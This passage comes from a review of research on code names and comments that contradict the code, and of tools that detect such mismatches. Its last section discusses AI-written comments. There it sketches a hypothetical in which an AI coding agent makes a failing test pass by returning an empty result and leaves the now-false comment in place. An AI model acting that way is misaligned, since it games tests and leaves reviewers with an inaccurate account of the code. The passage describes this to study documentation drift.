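    long now = System.currentTimeMillis();
    if (now <= expires) return VALID;
    expires = now + delay;
    return delegate.isValid();
}

// Less than the comment suggests
/** Returns the object's children, or an empty array if it has none. */
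Object[] getChildren(Object o) {
    return new Object[0];
}

// A method whose comment describes the opposite
/** Returns true if back navigation is possible. */
boolean isNavigateForwardEnabled() { ... }

// An attribute whose comment describes the opposite
/** Default exclude pattern */
String INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT = "...";
```

`getChildren` returns an empty array whether or not the object has children. It may be a default that programmers should override, but this isn't in the comment.

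The name `isValid` suggests a yes-or-no answer, but the method returns a number with three possible values. In Java, a programmer who writes `if (isValid())` gets a compiler error, because a condition has to be true or false. In C++, any nonzero number counts as true, so the same mistake could go unnoticed.

The catalogue lists `isValid` only for its return type, but its body is more surprising, because few readers would expect a method with that name to change its own next answer. Until a set time has passed, the method returns "valid" without checking anything. After that, it restarts the clock and returns the result of another object's check. If that result is "invalid", a second call a moment later will return "valid", because the clock has just restarted.

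Most of the tool's rules compare names with types and comments. A few check the method's body, but only for simple features, such as whether it contains a condition. No rule tests whether a method computes what its name suggests, so the tool cannot find the fault in `remove_duplicates`.

### How common the conflicts are, and what developers think of them

The tool reported 10,072 conflicts in 11 releases of Java and C++ programs, or about three for every 100 methods and 7.5 for every 100 attributes. In an earlier check on some of these programs, about 72% of its reports were correct. If that rate held for all 11 releases, about 7,250 of the reported conflicts were real.

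Arnaoudova and colleagues also showed 17 examples of conflicts and eight examples without any to 30 developers who didn't know the code. Of these developers, 11 were professionals and 19 were graduate students. Overall, 69% judged the conflicts to be poor or very poor practice, while the typical rating for the other examples was "good". Their opinions varied widely between types of conflict:

| Conflict | How often the tool reported it | Developers who judged it poor |
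|---|---|---|
| `get` method does more than fetch a value | 2.7% of such methods | 36% |
| Singular name, but the method returns a collection | 1.7% | 37% |
| `is` method returns something other than true or false | 7.4% | 60% |
| `get` method returns nothing | 0.5% | over 80% |
| `is` method returns nothing | 1.2% | over 80% |
| Comment contradicts the method's header | 2.5% of methods with comments | over 80% |

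These ratings are a poor guide to which conflicts are dangerous. Developers strongly disliked `get` and `is` methods that return nothing, but the compiler would stop anyone who tried to use the missing result. They were most lenient towards `get` methods that do extra work, even though a caller would get no warning. The example they saw, `getImageData`, created a new object on every call instead of fetching the stored one.

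The ratings also don't show that developers would have noticed the conflicts by themselves. The researchers asked a specific question about each example, such as whether "get" was a good word for a method with that implementation. These questions may have kept developers from commenting on something else, such as the code's speed, but they also directed developers to the conflict.

Developers were more forgiving of conflicts in their own projects. The researchers gave 14 of them the definition of each conflict and showed them examples from code they worked on, and 51% judged the practice poor. The projects later removed five of the 47 conflicts. When developers knew how a conflict had arisen, they most often said that the code had changed since someone named it (eight cases) or that the name was a deliberate choice (seven).

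### Looking for a bug among false names and comments

*The Effect of Poor Source Code Lexicon and Readability on Developers' Cognitive Load* (Fakhoury, Ma and Arnaoudova, 2018) tested whether method names that contradict the method hinder readers. Fifteen students looked for bugs in Java methods while a headband measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues) added ten students and analysed all 25 together, including five who had never used Java.

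Researchers took three methods of 30 to 40 lines from open-source projects and put a one-line bug in each. They prepared four versions: one with no other changes, one with conflicting names and comments, one with poor layout and structure, and one with both problems. In one method, they changed the name `firstIndexOfAny` to `setFirstIndexOfAny`, although the method sets nothing, and changed its comment to describe the last index instead of the first. They also renamed a list of strings from `searchStrings` to the singular `potentialString` and added a comment about a condition that wasn't in the code.

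Each student looked for the bug in all three methods, each in a different version, and could give up at any time. In this table, the figures for the ten added students come from subtracting the 2018 counts from the later ones:

| Version | Bugs found, first 15 students | Bugs found, ten added students | Bugs found, all 25 | Average time, all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 13 of 17 | 3 min 21 s |
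| Conflicting names and comments | 9 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 13 of 20 | 5 min 13 s |
| Poor layout and structure | 7 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 11 of 20 | 4 min 3 s |
| Both problems | 4 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 18 | 4 min 57 s |

Neither paper reports a significance test for the number of bugs found. If conflicts had no effect and each attempt were independent, a gap as large as the one between 13 of 17 and 13 of 20 would arise by chance about half the time. The ten added students found exactly half the bugs in every version, so they provide no further evidence that conflicts make people miss bugs. (The text of the later paper counts 44 bugs found in total, while its table adds up to 45.)

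The evidence that conflicts slow readers down is somewhat better. By the same subtraction, the added students took about 2.7 minutes on average with clean code and 5.5 minutes with conflicting names and comments. The researchers did not report a significance test for this difference either. The task may also have exaggerated the difference, because people who know a method contains a bug have good reason to investigate a false comment that someone reading for another purpose might pass over.

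### What the headband measured

The headband shone near-infrared light into the forehead to measure the balance of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood. Active brain tissue uses more oxygen, and earlier research had linked this balance to how difficult a task is. Blood flow takes about six seconds to respond, so the researchers matched each reading to where the student had been looking six seconds earlier.

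In a 2018 study, students' average mental effort was significantly higher when reading code with conflicting names and comments than when reading clean code. This main comparison used only seven students, but the analysis of all 25 was consistent with that result. Mental effort was highest on the conflicting names themselves, but it also rose on other words in the same methods.

Fakhoury and colleagues found that students spent more of their time near their own maximum reading when names and comments conflicted with the code. The researchers rescaled the readings so that each student's lowest value during a method became 0 and their highest became 1. Readings of 2, 3 and 4 then average 0.5, as do readings of 12, 13 and 14, while readings of 2, 4 and 4 average 0.67. These averages therefore don't show whether the students worked harder overall, although the longer times make it plausible.

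Other signs of difficulty matched the blood-oxygen readings poorly. Students looked significantly longer at names in the conflicting version for only one of the three methods. Their difficulty ratings barely correlated with load. Students who thought they had found the bug tended to rate the task as easier, even when they were wrong.

### Less brain activity with familiar code

If conflicting names increase effort, accurate ones might reduce it. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. Eleven programmers studied short Java methods, then saw altered versions in the scanner and had up to 30 seconds to decide whether each still did the same thing as the original.

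In *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension*, Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues (2018) compared versions of code with meaningful names such as `arrayAverage`, which they treated as beacons, to versions with scrambled names such as `ayyaoAwyyaky`. They also varied the layout. They "failed to find a significant effect from beacons", and brain activity did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

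Siegmund and colleagues nevertheless say in the abstract of their 2017 paper that lower activation confirmed that beacons ease comprehension. That lower activation came from a different comparison, between all versions of the methods the programmers had studied and a separate set with uninformative names. The tasks also differed, since the separate set required programmers to work out the output for a given input, which takes more calculation than deciding whether a method is familiar. Siegmund and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have recognised the studied methods without doing much to understand them. They also found no difference in the pattern of activity between reading these methods and searching code for syntax errors such as missing semicolons.

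Lower brain activation can show that a task took less effort than an otherwise comparable one, but not that the reader understood the code. Someone who correctly recognises a method and someone who mistakes it for a familiar one may both find it easy. To tell them apart, researchers have to check what each person thinks the code does.

In *Towards a Cognitive Model of Dynamic Debugging*, Hu, Santiesteban and colleagues asked 28 programmers to fix faulty Python programs while wearing a cap that measured blood oxygen. They varied the structure of the variable names and replaced some with made-up words. The names affected mental load but made no significant difference to how long people took or whether they succeeded. The programmers could run the code to test their fixes, which may have helped them recover from any confusion the names caused.

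### Misleading names that cost no effort

When a conflict makes readers work harder, they have often noticed it. Six of the students in the larger Fakhoury experiment remarked on the comment about a missing condition, and all six said they had spent time searching the code for it. They knew that something was wrong, though they may have lost several minutes searching.

Readers sometimes notice a conflict with little effort. In the 2018 experiment, two students saw that a variable called `replacementValues` held only one value. They worked out its meaning from the context, and their cognitive load on that name was low. Another student, in the larger group, did not notice a similar plural name until the researchers pointed it out. The student then realised that they had been thinking of the variable as several values throughout the task.

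This student's experience suggests that the most dangerous misleading name may be one that takes the reader no extra effort. In Brooks's theory, a reader who accepts a false name has no more reason to investigate than a reader who accepts a true one, so both should make the same effort. The two developers who misread `replaceChars` in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment fit this description, but nobody measured their mental load.

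Some of the 2018 results from Fakhoury and colleagues support this. Six students each read a clean method and one that combined conflicting names with poor layout. All six found the bug in the clean method, but only two found the bug in the other. Those two had a higher cognitive load on it than on the clean method, while the four who missed the bug had a lower average load. The researchers concluded from the students' answers that the names and layout had misled the four.

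Another possible explanation is that the four gave up. The researchers suggest that load stays low when a reader can't follow the code well enough to trace it, and that obviously messy code may make people less careful. Low blood-oxygen readings could reflect either a confident mistake or a lack of effort. To test the idea properly, an experimenter would have to ask people what a method does without hinting at a problem, then compare the load of those who believed a false name with that of people who read an accurate one.

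The survey of outside developers gives the clearest sign that a misleading name can seem harmless. Three of the developers who approved of the name `isValid` also wrote down what they thought its return values meant, and all three assumed there were two values. The code they saw showed that the method returned an integer but didn't list the possible values, so they had to guess.

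## Comments that no longer match the code, and tools that find them

A comment can be accurate when a programmer writes it and become false later without anybody editing it. A false comment causes no error messages or test failures, so it stays until somebody compares it with the code.

### How a true comment becomes false

Developers often change code and forget to update the comment. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from the histories of open-source Java projects. In Alluxio, a developer renamed the variable `mIn` to `mStream` throughout a class but left `mIn` in one method's comment, where it stayed for 20 days. In bitcoinj, a developer fixed a bug by renaming a setting from `connectionTimeoutMillis` to `connectTimeoutMillis`. A comment in the same class contained an example with the old name, so anyone who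 copied the example would have copied the bug.

Developers also copy comments to places where they don't belong. In a QR code generator, a developer copied a comment from one line that calculated an array element to another that calculated one differently, so the comment was true only of the first line.

Some comments are wrong from the start, because the programmer described the code they had in mind rather than the code they wrote. According to its comment, the `getPath()` method in WordPress for Android was meant to send a request to a statistics service, but it only had to return the request's address. Wen and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a comment like this had always been wrong. They also describe research by McBurney and McMillan in which programmers summarising their own code relied on the source less than other readers did. Someone who already knows what the code is for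 can easily summarise it without checking the code itself.

A comment can go out of date even when the code stays the same. The developers of PSI Probe, a monitoring tool, supported version 8.5 of the Tomcat web server before its official release and noted this in a comment. The comment became obsolete when Tomcat 8.5 came out.

### How often it happens

Wen and colleagues analysed 3.3 million commits (recorded sets of changes) from 1,500 popular Java projects. When developers changed the code of a method, they changed that method's comments 7% of the time and the comment on the whole class 13% of the time. This means 13% to 20% of code changes came with a comment change, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

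The other 80% or more did not necessarily leave a false comment behind. If a developer rewrites a loop to run faster, a comment such as "sorts the list" is still true. Developers changed a method's comments more often after editing a condition (14%) than after editing a fixed value such as a number or text (3%). That may be reasonable, since conditions affect what a method does, but the bitcoinj example shows that a fixed value can matter too.

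Counting comment changes can also overstate how well developers keep comments up to date. In version 7 of Pharo, a programming system based on the Smalltalk language, developers changed 7.9% of existing class comments together with the code. *What do class comments tell us?* (2020) examined a sample of these changes and found that only half related to the code change.

Developers who don't update a comment when they change the code may seldom come back to fix it. In three projects that Fluri and colleagues studied in 2007, when a code change led developers to change a comment, they made both changes in the same commit 97% of the time.

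None of these figures is the share of comments that are false. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, point out that nobody knows this share, because finding it would take either an enormous amount of manual inspection or a very accurate detection tool. They examined 4,474 commits that mentioned Javadoc, the standard format for comments that describe Java classes and methods. In 55 of them, developers had corrected false descriptions, affecting 107 methods in all. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed.

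### Do false comments lead to bugs?

In a few cases, a wrong comment almost certainly misled a programmer. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) describes two from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. According to the comment in one case, programmers had to release the memory returned by the function `PR_strdup` with `delete[]`, but the correct way was to call `PR_free`. Code in another file used `delete[]`, and a bug report identified both the wrong comment and the wrong call.

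The other case involved functions for sending and receiving data. Their comments described them as blocking, meaning they don't return until they have finished. Whether they block actually depends on how the program has set up the connection. If the connection is non-blocking, a function can return after writing only some of the data, and a caller written to match the comment may lose the rest. According to a Mozilla bug report, the comments had misled many developers and "some very wrong code" had resulted.

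These reports are good evidence because people who knew the code traced the mistake to the comment, but they can't show how common such mistakes are. Tan and colleagues also found at least 62 bug reports for the FreeBSD operating system that were only about incorrect or confusing comments, so developers consider such comments worth fixing.

In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) looked for a statistical link between inconsistent comments and new bugs in eight Apache projects. They sampled commits that had introduced bugs and an equal number that had not, and compared the methods in each commit with versions from the previous seven days. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to classify whether the comments matched the code.

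Of the comparisons with a mismatched comment, 60% involved a commit that introduced a bug, against 50% of those with a matching comment. The paper's phrase "1.5 times more likely" refers to the odds ratio, 1.52; 60% is only 1.2 times 50%. Another table in the paper has different totals, which give an odds ratio of about 1.42. The ratio ranged from 0.72 to 2.68 between projects. Over 14 days, the overall ratio fell to 1.14, and it was below 1 in three of the eight projects, where mismatches were less common in the commits that introduced bugs.

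Radmanesh and colleagues conclude that mismatches between comments and code contribute to bugs, mostly soon after the mismatches appear. But a single commit could also introduce both the bug and the mismatch, which would explain their results just as well. Suppose a comment correctly describes a method as returning an empty list when it finds nothing, and a developer accidentally makes the method return an error instead. The comment is now wrong and the code has a bug, but nobody was misled by the comment. The researchers compared each comment with the code as it stood after the sampled commit, so they would count this case as support for a link between mismatches and bugs.

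Only a comment that was already false before the commit could have misled the developer who made the commit. Radmanesh and colleagues identified such comments but combined them with the new mismatches when calculating the odds ratio. Large commits are also a problem, because each one can contribute many comparisons and has more chances to introduce both bugs and mismatches.

An earlier study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2012), summarised by Radmanesh and colleagues, found that information about how developers update comments improved predictions of future bugs in FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse. But the study recorded only whether code and comments changed together, without checking whether the comments were true. A developer who skips a usual comment update may be in a hurry, and that haste could also cause bugs.

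Controlled experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides who sees which comments. In an experiment by Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), which Wen and colleagues describe, 48 programmers understood code better with comments than without. This supports reading comments, but a comparison with uncommented code can't show how much harm a false comment does. Fakhoury and colleagues planted false comments but also changed the names, so they couldn't separate the effect of the comments from that of the names.

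### Two ways to use the same comment

A reader can read a comment instead of the code, or can treat the comment as a statement of what the code should do and check whether the code does it. Checking takes longer because the reader has to read both.

The constructed Python function `remove_duplicates` only collapses equal neighbours, but its docstring is "Return the items without duplicates, in their original order." A programmer who reads only the docstring may end up with duplicates in the result. A test based on the docstring, which passes in `[3, 5, 3]` and expects `[3, 5]`, fails and exposes the bug.

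The second programmer would have had trouble finding the bug without the docstring or the name, because the code is wrong only if its author wanted to remove every duplicate. A comment records what the author wanted if they wrote it with that in mind. If a person or a language model writes the comment afterwards by describing the loop, it will match the loop, including the bug.

When a comment and the code disagree, either one can be wrong. Tan and colleagues give two similar-looking examples involving locks, which stop different parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time. According to a comment in the Linux kernel, any code that calls the function `reset_hardware` must already hold a particular lock, but the function `in2000_bus_reset` called it without acquiring that lock. The comment was right, and the Linux developers fixed the bug. In Mozilla, a comment on the function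 `ConvertToSID` also required the caller to hold a lock, but the calling code released that lock just before the call. This time the code was right, and a developer replied that they should have removed the comment.

A programmer who read the Linux comment as a description of the code would assume that every caller held the lock. In Mozilla, the same assumption could lead a programmer to add an unnecessary lock or rely on protection that wasn't there. Checking the callers would reveal the conflict in both projects, but the programmer would still have to find out whether to change the comment or the code.

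### Rules taken from comments

Tan and colleagues built a tool, iComment, to do this kind of checking automatically. It handled comments about locks and about which functions may call which others. For locks, it first selected comments that contained the word "lock" and at least one related word, such as "hold" or "acquire". A classifier, trained on comments the researchers labelled by hand, then matched each comment to a template such as "this lock must be claimed before entering this function". iComment filled in the template with names from the comment and the code next to it.

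The tool then followed the possible paths through the program and counted how often the code obeyed each rule. Suppose ten places in a program call a function whose comment requires a lock. If nine of them hold the lock, iComment reports the tenth as a likely bug. If only one does, it reports the comment as probably wrong. If five do, it reports nothing, because it flags the code only when at least about 80% of the calls follow the rule, and the comment only when more than 75% break it.

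This is a sensible way to guess whether the comment or the code is wrong, but it relies on most callers being right. If most programmers have forgotten to acquire the lock, iComment will report an accurate comment as wrong. The researchers deliberately leaned towards faulting comments because code, unlike comments, has usually been tested.

Tan and colleagues ran iComment on Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. It extracted 1,832 rules and produced 98 reports, of which 60 were real mismatches and 38 were false alarms. By the researchers' count, 33 of the mismatches were bugs and 27 were bad comments. Developers had confirmed 19 of them by the time of publication. One of the confirmed Linux bugs was in a function with the comment "surely we need some locking for traversing the list?", and the list did need locking.

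At least 37 of the mismatches would have been very hard to find from the code alone, because the code was consistent with itself and conflicted only with the comment. These are the clearest cases of a comment adding information that a careful reader of the code would lack. However, iComment had only 12 templates and couldn't detect anything that didn't fit one of them.

### Tests taken from Javadoc

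In *@tComment*, Tan, Marinov and colleagues (2012) tested comments by running the code. Their tool checked comments about `null`, Java's marker for a missing object. Passing `null` to a method that needs a real object is a common mistake, and about a quarter of the Javadoc comments in the seven projects they studied mentioned it.

The tool used simple rules to interpret these comments. If "not" or "never" appeared within three words of "null", it inferred that the method should throw an exception, Java's way of signalling an error, when it received `null`. Otherwise, it inferred that the method should run normally. These rules would give the wrong result for a phrase such as "null is not a problem", but programmers tend to write about `null` in a few standard ways, and the tool interpreted 97% to 100% of the comments correctly.

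It then generated random tests and compared the results with what it had inferred. One example came from Joda-Time, a library for handling dates:

```java
/** @param chrono  the chronology to use, not null */
void setPeriod(long duration, Chronology chrono)
```

The tool called `setPeriod` with `null` as the chronology. According to the comment, the method should have thrown an exception, but it finished normally, so the tool reported a mismatch. An ordinary random testing tool would have ignored this test, because the method finished without an error and only the comment gave a reason to expect one.

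The tool found 29 mismatches in the seven projects. The researchers reported 16 to the developers, who had fixed five by publication, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. Five is a small number, but these fixes show that a failed test does not always reveal a bug in the program.

*Translating code comments to procedure specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach to a wider range of Javadoc. Its tool, Jdoctor, turned comments into conditions that a program can check. Of the conditions it produced, 92% were right, and it produced 83% of those it should have. It still handled only the sections of a comment that describe parameters, return values and exceptions.

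### Models trained on developers' edits

Rule-based tools find only the kinds of mismatch their designers anticipated. In 2021, Panthaplackel and colleagues instead trained a neural network on past edits to perform just-in-time detection. Just-in-time detection checks a comment when a developer changes the code, whereas post-hoc detection looks for false comments already in a project. The just-in-time approach has more information because it uses both the old and the new code, along with the assumption that the comment matched the old code.

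Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) explain in *CCISOLVER* how the training examples, taken from 1,518 Java projects, were labelled without anyone having to read them. If a developer had changed a comment along with the code, the old comment counted as inconsistent with the new code, and if the developer had changed only the code, the comment counted as consistent.

Zhong and colleagues checked 600 of the examples labelled inconsistent and found that 274 (46%) were not real mismatches. Usually the developer had only added or removed detail in the comment. In one case, "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" became "Removes the account from the database", and both were true.

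A more awkward flaw is that the "consistent" label includes outdated comments that developers forgot to update. These comments didn't change, so they count as consistent, even though they are what the tool is supposed to find. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when developers update comments, so it will be wrong wherever developers tend to forget.

Zhong and colleagues cleaned the data by removing duplicates and trivial edits and having three large language models vote on whether the remaining mismatches were real. They then trained CCISolver, which uses a small model to detect mismatches and a larger one to rewrite the comments. Researchers usually score such tools by precision, the share of reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real mismatches that the tool reports, which are combined in the F1 score. The detector reached an F1 score of 89.5% on the cleaned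 data, and human judges considered 65% of CCISolver's rewritten comments successful.

Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, raised the detection score to 93.4% with a model that receives each edit labelled as an addition, deletion or replacement. On the original data, they report scores of 82.0% for Panthaplackel's model and 90.9% for their own.

These are high scores, but the original data contained equal numbers of matches and mismatches, and false comments are probably much rarer in real projects. Kiecker and colleagues tested two earlier detectors, DocChecker and C4RLLaMA, on false comments that developers had later corrected. With equal numbers of false and corrected comments, the detectors' precision was between 45% and 53%, about what guessing would achieve. When only one comment in ten was false, precision fell to between 8% and 13%.

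More revealingly, when DocChecker flagged a false comment, it nearly always flagged the corrected version too, so it can't have been responding to the error. The comparison put C4RLLaMA at a disadvantage because it used cases where developers had changed only the comments, whereas other researchers had tested C4RLLaMA on changes to code. Kiecker and colleagues did not test CCISolver.

### CASCADE step by step

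Kiecker and colleagues designed their own tool, CASCADE, mainly to avoid false alarms. Their example is a method from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. Here is a simplified version:

```java
/**
 * Checks whether a string starts with any of several prefixes.
 * @return true if it does, case insensitive
 */
boolean startsWithAny(String string, String... prefixes) {
    for (String prefix : prefixes) {
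        if (startsWith(string, prefix)) return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

According to the comment, the method ignores case, so "HELLO World!" should count as starting with "hell", but the method is case-sensitive. The comment probably came from one of the case-insensitive methods in the same class. A reader can't find the error in the code shown here, because the comparison happens several calls further down, inside `startsWith`.

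Simply asking a language model did not work well. GPT-4.1 mini usually answered no when the researchers asked whether a comment and its code were inconsistent, but it sometimes also answered no when they asked whether the two were consistent. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with commit messages, the short descriptions developers attach to their changes. Six open models caught 86% of planted mismatches on average, but also rejected 36% of accurate messages.

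CASCADE uses a language model to write code and tests, and decides from the results of running them:

1. The model lists behaviours that the comment describes, in the form "if this condition holds, then this should happen".
2. The model writes a test for each behaviour. It can use the rest of the class to see how to call the method.
3. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing method. If they don't compile, the model has three attempts to repair them. If they still don't compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE reports nothing.
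4. If at least one test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from its header and comment, without seeing the original body.
5. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version.
6. It reports a mismatch if at least one test failed on the old version and passes on the new one, and no test passed on the old version and fails on the new one.

The new version is there to check the tests. A test can fail because the comment is false, but also because the model misunderstood the comment. If the model has written a faulty test, the new method will probably fail it too. These are some possible tests for `startsWithAny`:

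| Text | Prefixes | Expected result | Existing method | New method | What CASCADE does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELLO World! | hell | true | fails | passes | Counts it as evidence of a mismatch |
| hello world! | he, world | false | fails | fails | Ignores the test |
| Hello | a | false | passes | passes | Ignores the test |
| Hello | a | false | passes | fails | Drops the whole method |

The second test is faulty because the model wrote it as if the text must start with every prefix. The last row shows what would happen if the new method were badly wrong, for instance by always returning true. No result from such a method is reliable, so CASCADE reports nothing.

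A single faulty test can therefore hide a real mismatch. The paper's version of the second test uses "Hello world!" with a capital H and the prefixes "h", "he" and "world", and the authors expect both methods to fail it. But the existing method is case-sensitive, so it would find no match and pass. The new method would ignore case and fail, and CASCADE would drop `startsWithAny` without reporting the mismatch.

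### What fewer false alarms cost

Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on 71 methods with false comments and the same 71 methods after developers had corrected the comments. They also measured what each stage contributed:

| Rule for reporting a mismatch | Real mismatches found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the existing method | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| The new method must also pass a test that the existing one failed | 17 | 3 | 85% |
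| No test may pass on the old method and fail on the new one | 15 | 2 | 88% |

Adding the new method removed 24 false alarms but also discarded 24 real mismatches. The full tool found only 21% of the false comments. The researchers accepted this because developers tend to abandon tools that waste their time, and a team that prefers to catch more errors can switch off the later stages.

Both remaining false alarms arose because the comment left something unclear and the model made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new method. The main weakness of the approach is that the same model writes both from the same comment, so the new method is useful for catching random slips but much less useful for catching a misreading that both share.

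When one comment in ten was false, CASCADE's precision dropped to 39%. This was because there were nine true comments for every false one, and each true comment could trigger a false alarm, not because the tool had become less accurate. Asking GPT-4.1 mini directly gave a precision between 10% and 20% on the same mixture, depending on the question.

The researchers also ran versions of CASCADE on 34 open-source projects in Java, C# and Rust. They give counts for nine of these, in which the tool checked 7,756 methods and flagged 74 mismatches. They judged 30 to be real and 44 to be false alarms. They reported 13 of the real ones to the projects, which have since fixed ten, and considered the other 17 too minor to report. The nine are all projects where they found something worth reporting, so the share of false alarms across all 34 may have been higher.

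If CASCADE missed four out of five mismatches here, as it did in the test, the nine projects would contain about 140, or just under 2% of the methods checked. The true figure could easily be quite different from this rough estimate. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o mini, for most of this work, and left out projects where they had nothing to report.

In some of these projects the comment was right. Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, has a method whose comment describes it as returning a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum:

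```csharp
return Convert.ToUInt64(Double() * (max - min) + min);
```

`Double()` produces a random fraction, which the method scales to the required range. If the minimum is close to the largest number the type can hold, a rounding error pushes the result over the limit and the program crashes. The code looks like the standard way to pick a random number from a range, and a reader who relied on the comment would have no reason to try such extreme values. CASCADE's tests included these values because the comment listed them as part of the permitted range.

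The opposite problem occurred in RustQuant, a finance library, where a method called `set_value` had correct code but an incomplete comment. The method stored a new value and returned the difference between it and the old one, but the comment didn't mention the difference. Methods with such names usually return the new value. The model treated this one the same way, as a human reader might, so the tests failed and CASCADE found the gap. The remedy was a fuller comment.

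Kiecker and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms in real projects to poor documentation. When a comment is vague, the model has to infer what the method should do, and a test may fail only because it inferred wrongly. Nearly any behaviour would fit a comment like "processes the order", so neither a tool nor a human reader can use it to check the code.

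## Comments and change descriptions written by AI coding agents

Comments usually become false when people change the code they describe. A language model can write a false comment even if nobody changes the code afterwards, because it generates text in order and often writes the comment first. When it writes a comment above a loop, it is describing code it hasn't written yet.

Later edits add a second risk when the author is an AI coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read files, change them and run tests with little supervision. Here is a constructed example:

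```python
def load_settings(path):
    # Use the default settings if the file is missing
    try:
        return read_settings(path)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return DEFAULTS
```

The comment is true at this point. Suppose a test then fails, and the agent gets it to pass by replacing the last line with `return {}`. The function now returns no settings when the file is missing. Agents often edit a file by replacing particular lines, so the old comment stays unless the agent changes it too.

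Experiments give some support to the idea that a model's comment works as a plan. There is much less evidence on how often agents leave outdated comments when they edit code, a problem also called *documentation drift*. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studied it in 29,669 pull requests, which are changes to a program proposed for others to review, with a written description. But its data record only how many lines each change added to and deleted from each file, which can't show whether a comment in an edited file is still true.

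### Comments as plans

*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the comments that 88 language models wrote while solving programming-contest problems. The amount varied widely even among models that solved more than 80% of the problems, with comments making up 0.1% of one model's output and 71.4% of another's.

Some models depend on these comments. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, solved 53.7% of the problems normally but only 39.2% when the researchers told it not to write comments. Other models did about as well without comments.

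To find out what makes a comment useful, Pan and colleagues took blocks of comments that stronger models had written at the top of their solutions, and had four weaker models continue from them. Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. The researchers also changed one important step in each correct block, so that it confidently described a method that wouldn't work:

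| Model writing the code | No added comments | Correct comments | One step made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |

The last column also shows that code doesn't always follow the comment above it. Gemma's programs passed the tests 74.2% of the time, although each began with a description of a method that should have failed, so most of those descriptions must have misdescribed the code. When a program failed, the model may have followed the bad plan, and the comment would then describe the faulty code accurately. A reader who checked only whether the comment matched the code would distrust the working program and accept the broken one.

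The researchers planted these false plans, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model departs from its own plan. They also checked only whether the programs passed their tests, not whether the code matched the comments.

### Comments written after the code

Models also make mistakes when describing finished code that they can see. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) gave three models 180 public Java methods without their comments and asked for a description of each. They then compared the 540 descriptions with the code and the original comments. At least half of the descriptions from StarCoder, an open model, contained a false statement, as did about a third of those from GPT-3 and a fifth of those from GPT-4.

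Some of the errors contradicted code that was directly in front of the model. One method for a statistical calculation contained this line, slightly simplified:

```java
if (a <= 0.0) { ret = Double.NaN; }
```

The method returns `NaN` ("not a number") without raising an error. But according to the model's comment, it throws an exception if `a` is not positive. Many Java methods reject bad input that way, so the comment matches what a reader would expect. A programmer who believed it might write exception-handling code that would never run.

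In other cases the model lacked information. It wrote that an object contained its start and end positions in the source code, and it could have found that this was wrong only by reading another class. It also referred to a method called `addOption` that didn't exist. For a method that sets how a program compresses a file, it wrote that any compression method in a certain list was allowed, when the original comment named only four. Nothing in the class indicated that restriction.

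These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Kang and colleagues also chose methods with especially long human comments, which probably gave the models more to get wrong, and counted a description as inaccurate if any statement in it was false. Still, the result shows that a comment written after the code can be false. The mismatch detectors they tried couldn't tell accurate comments from inaccurate ones.

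### What later studies of AI-written comments measured

In a more recent study, Pan and colleagues had a language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, label each comment line written by 13 models according to its intent. The seven labels included "rationale" for comments that explain a choice and "misleading" for those that are factually wrong about the code. It labelled at most 0.7% of any model's comment lines as misleading, and for seven models the figure was 0.0%. These results could easily give the impression that false comments have almost disappeared.

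Nobody knows whether this judge could detect false comments. The researchers checked it against 100 snippets that one of them had labelled by hand, but only two of these involved the "misleading" label. Agreement on that label was about zero, the level expected by chance (1 would be perfect), though two cases are too few for that figure to mean much. The judge may have missed nearly all the false comments, or there may have been very few to find.

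The study was designed to test whether models that explain their choices write better code, not to count false comments. The judge was good enough for that test, with agreement of 0.74 on "rationale". The share of comment lines giving a reason ranged from 3.5% to 40.7%. Stronger models tended to give reasons more often, but the link was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several kinds of comment.

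Letovsky and Soloway wanted programmers to document their reasons, but reasons are harder to check than descriptions. Anyone can test whether a function sorts a list. If a model writes that it chose one method because the method uses less memory, a reader can check the memory use but not whether that was why the model chose it.

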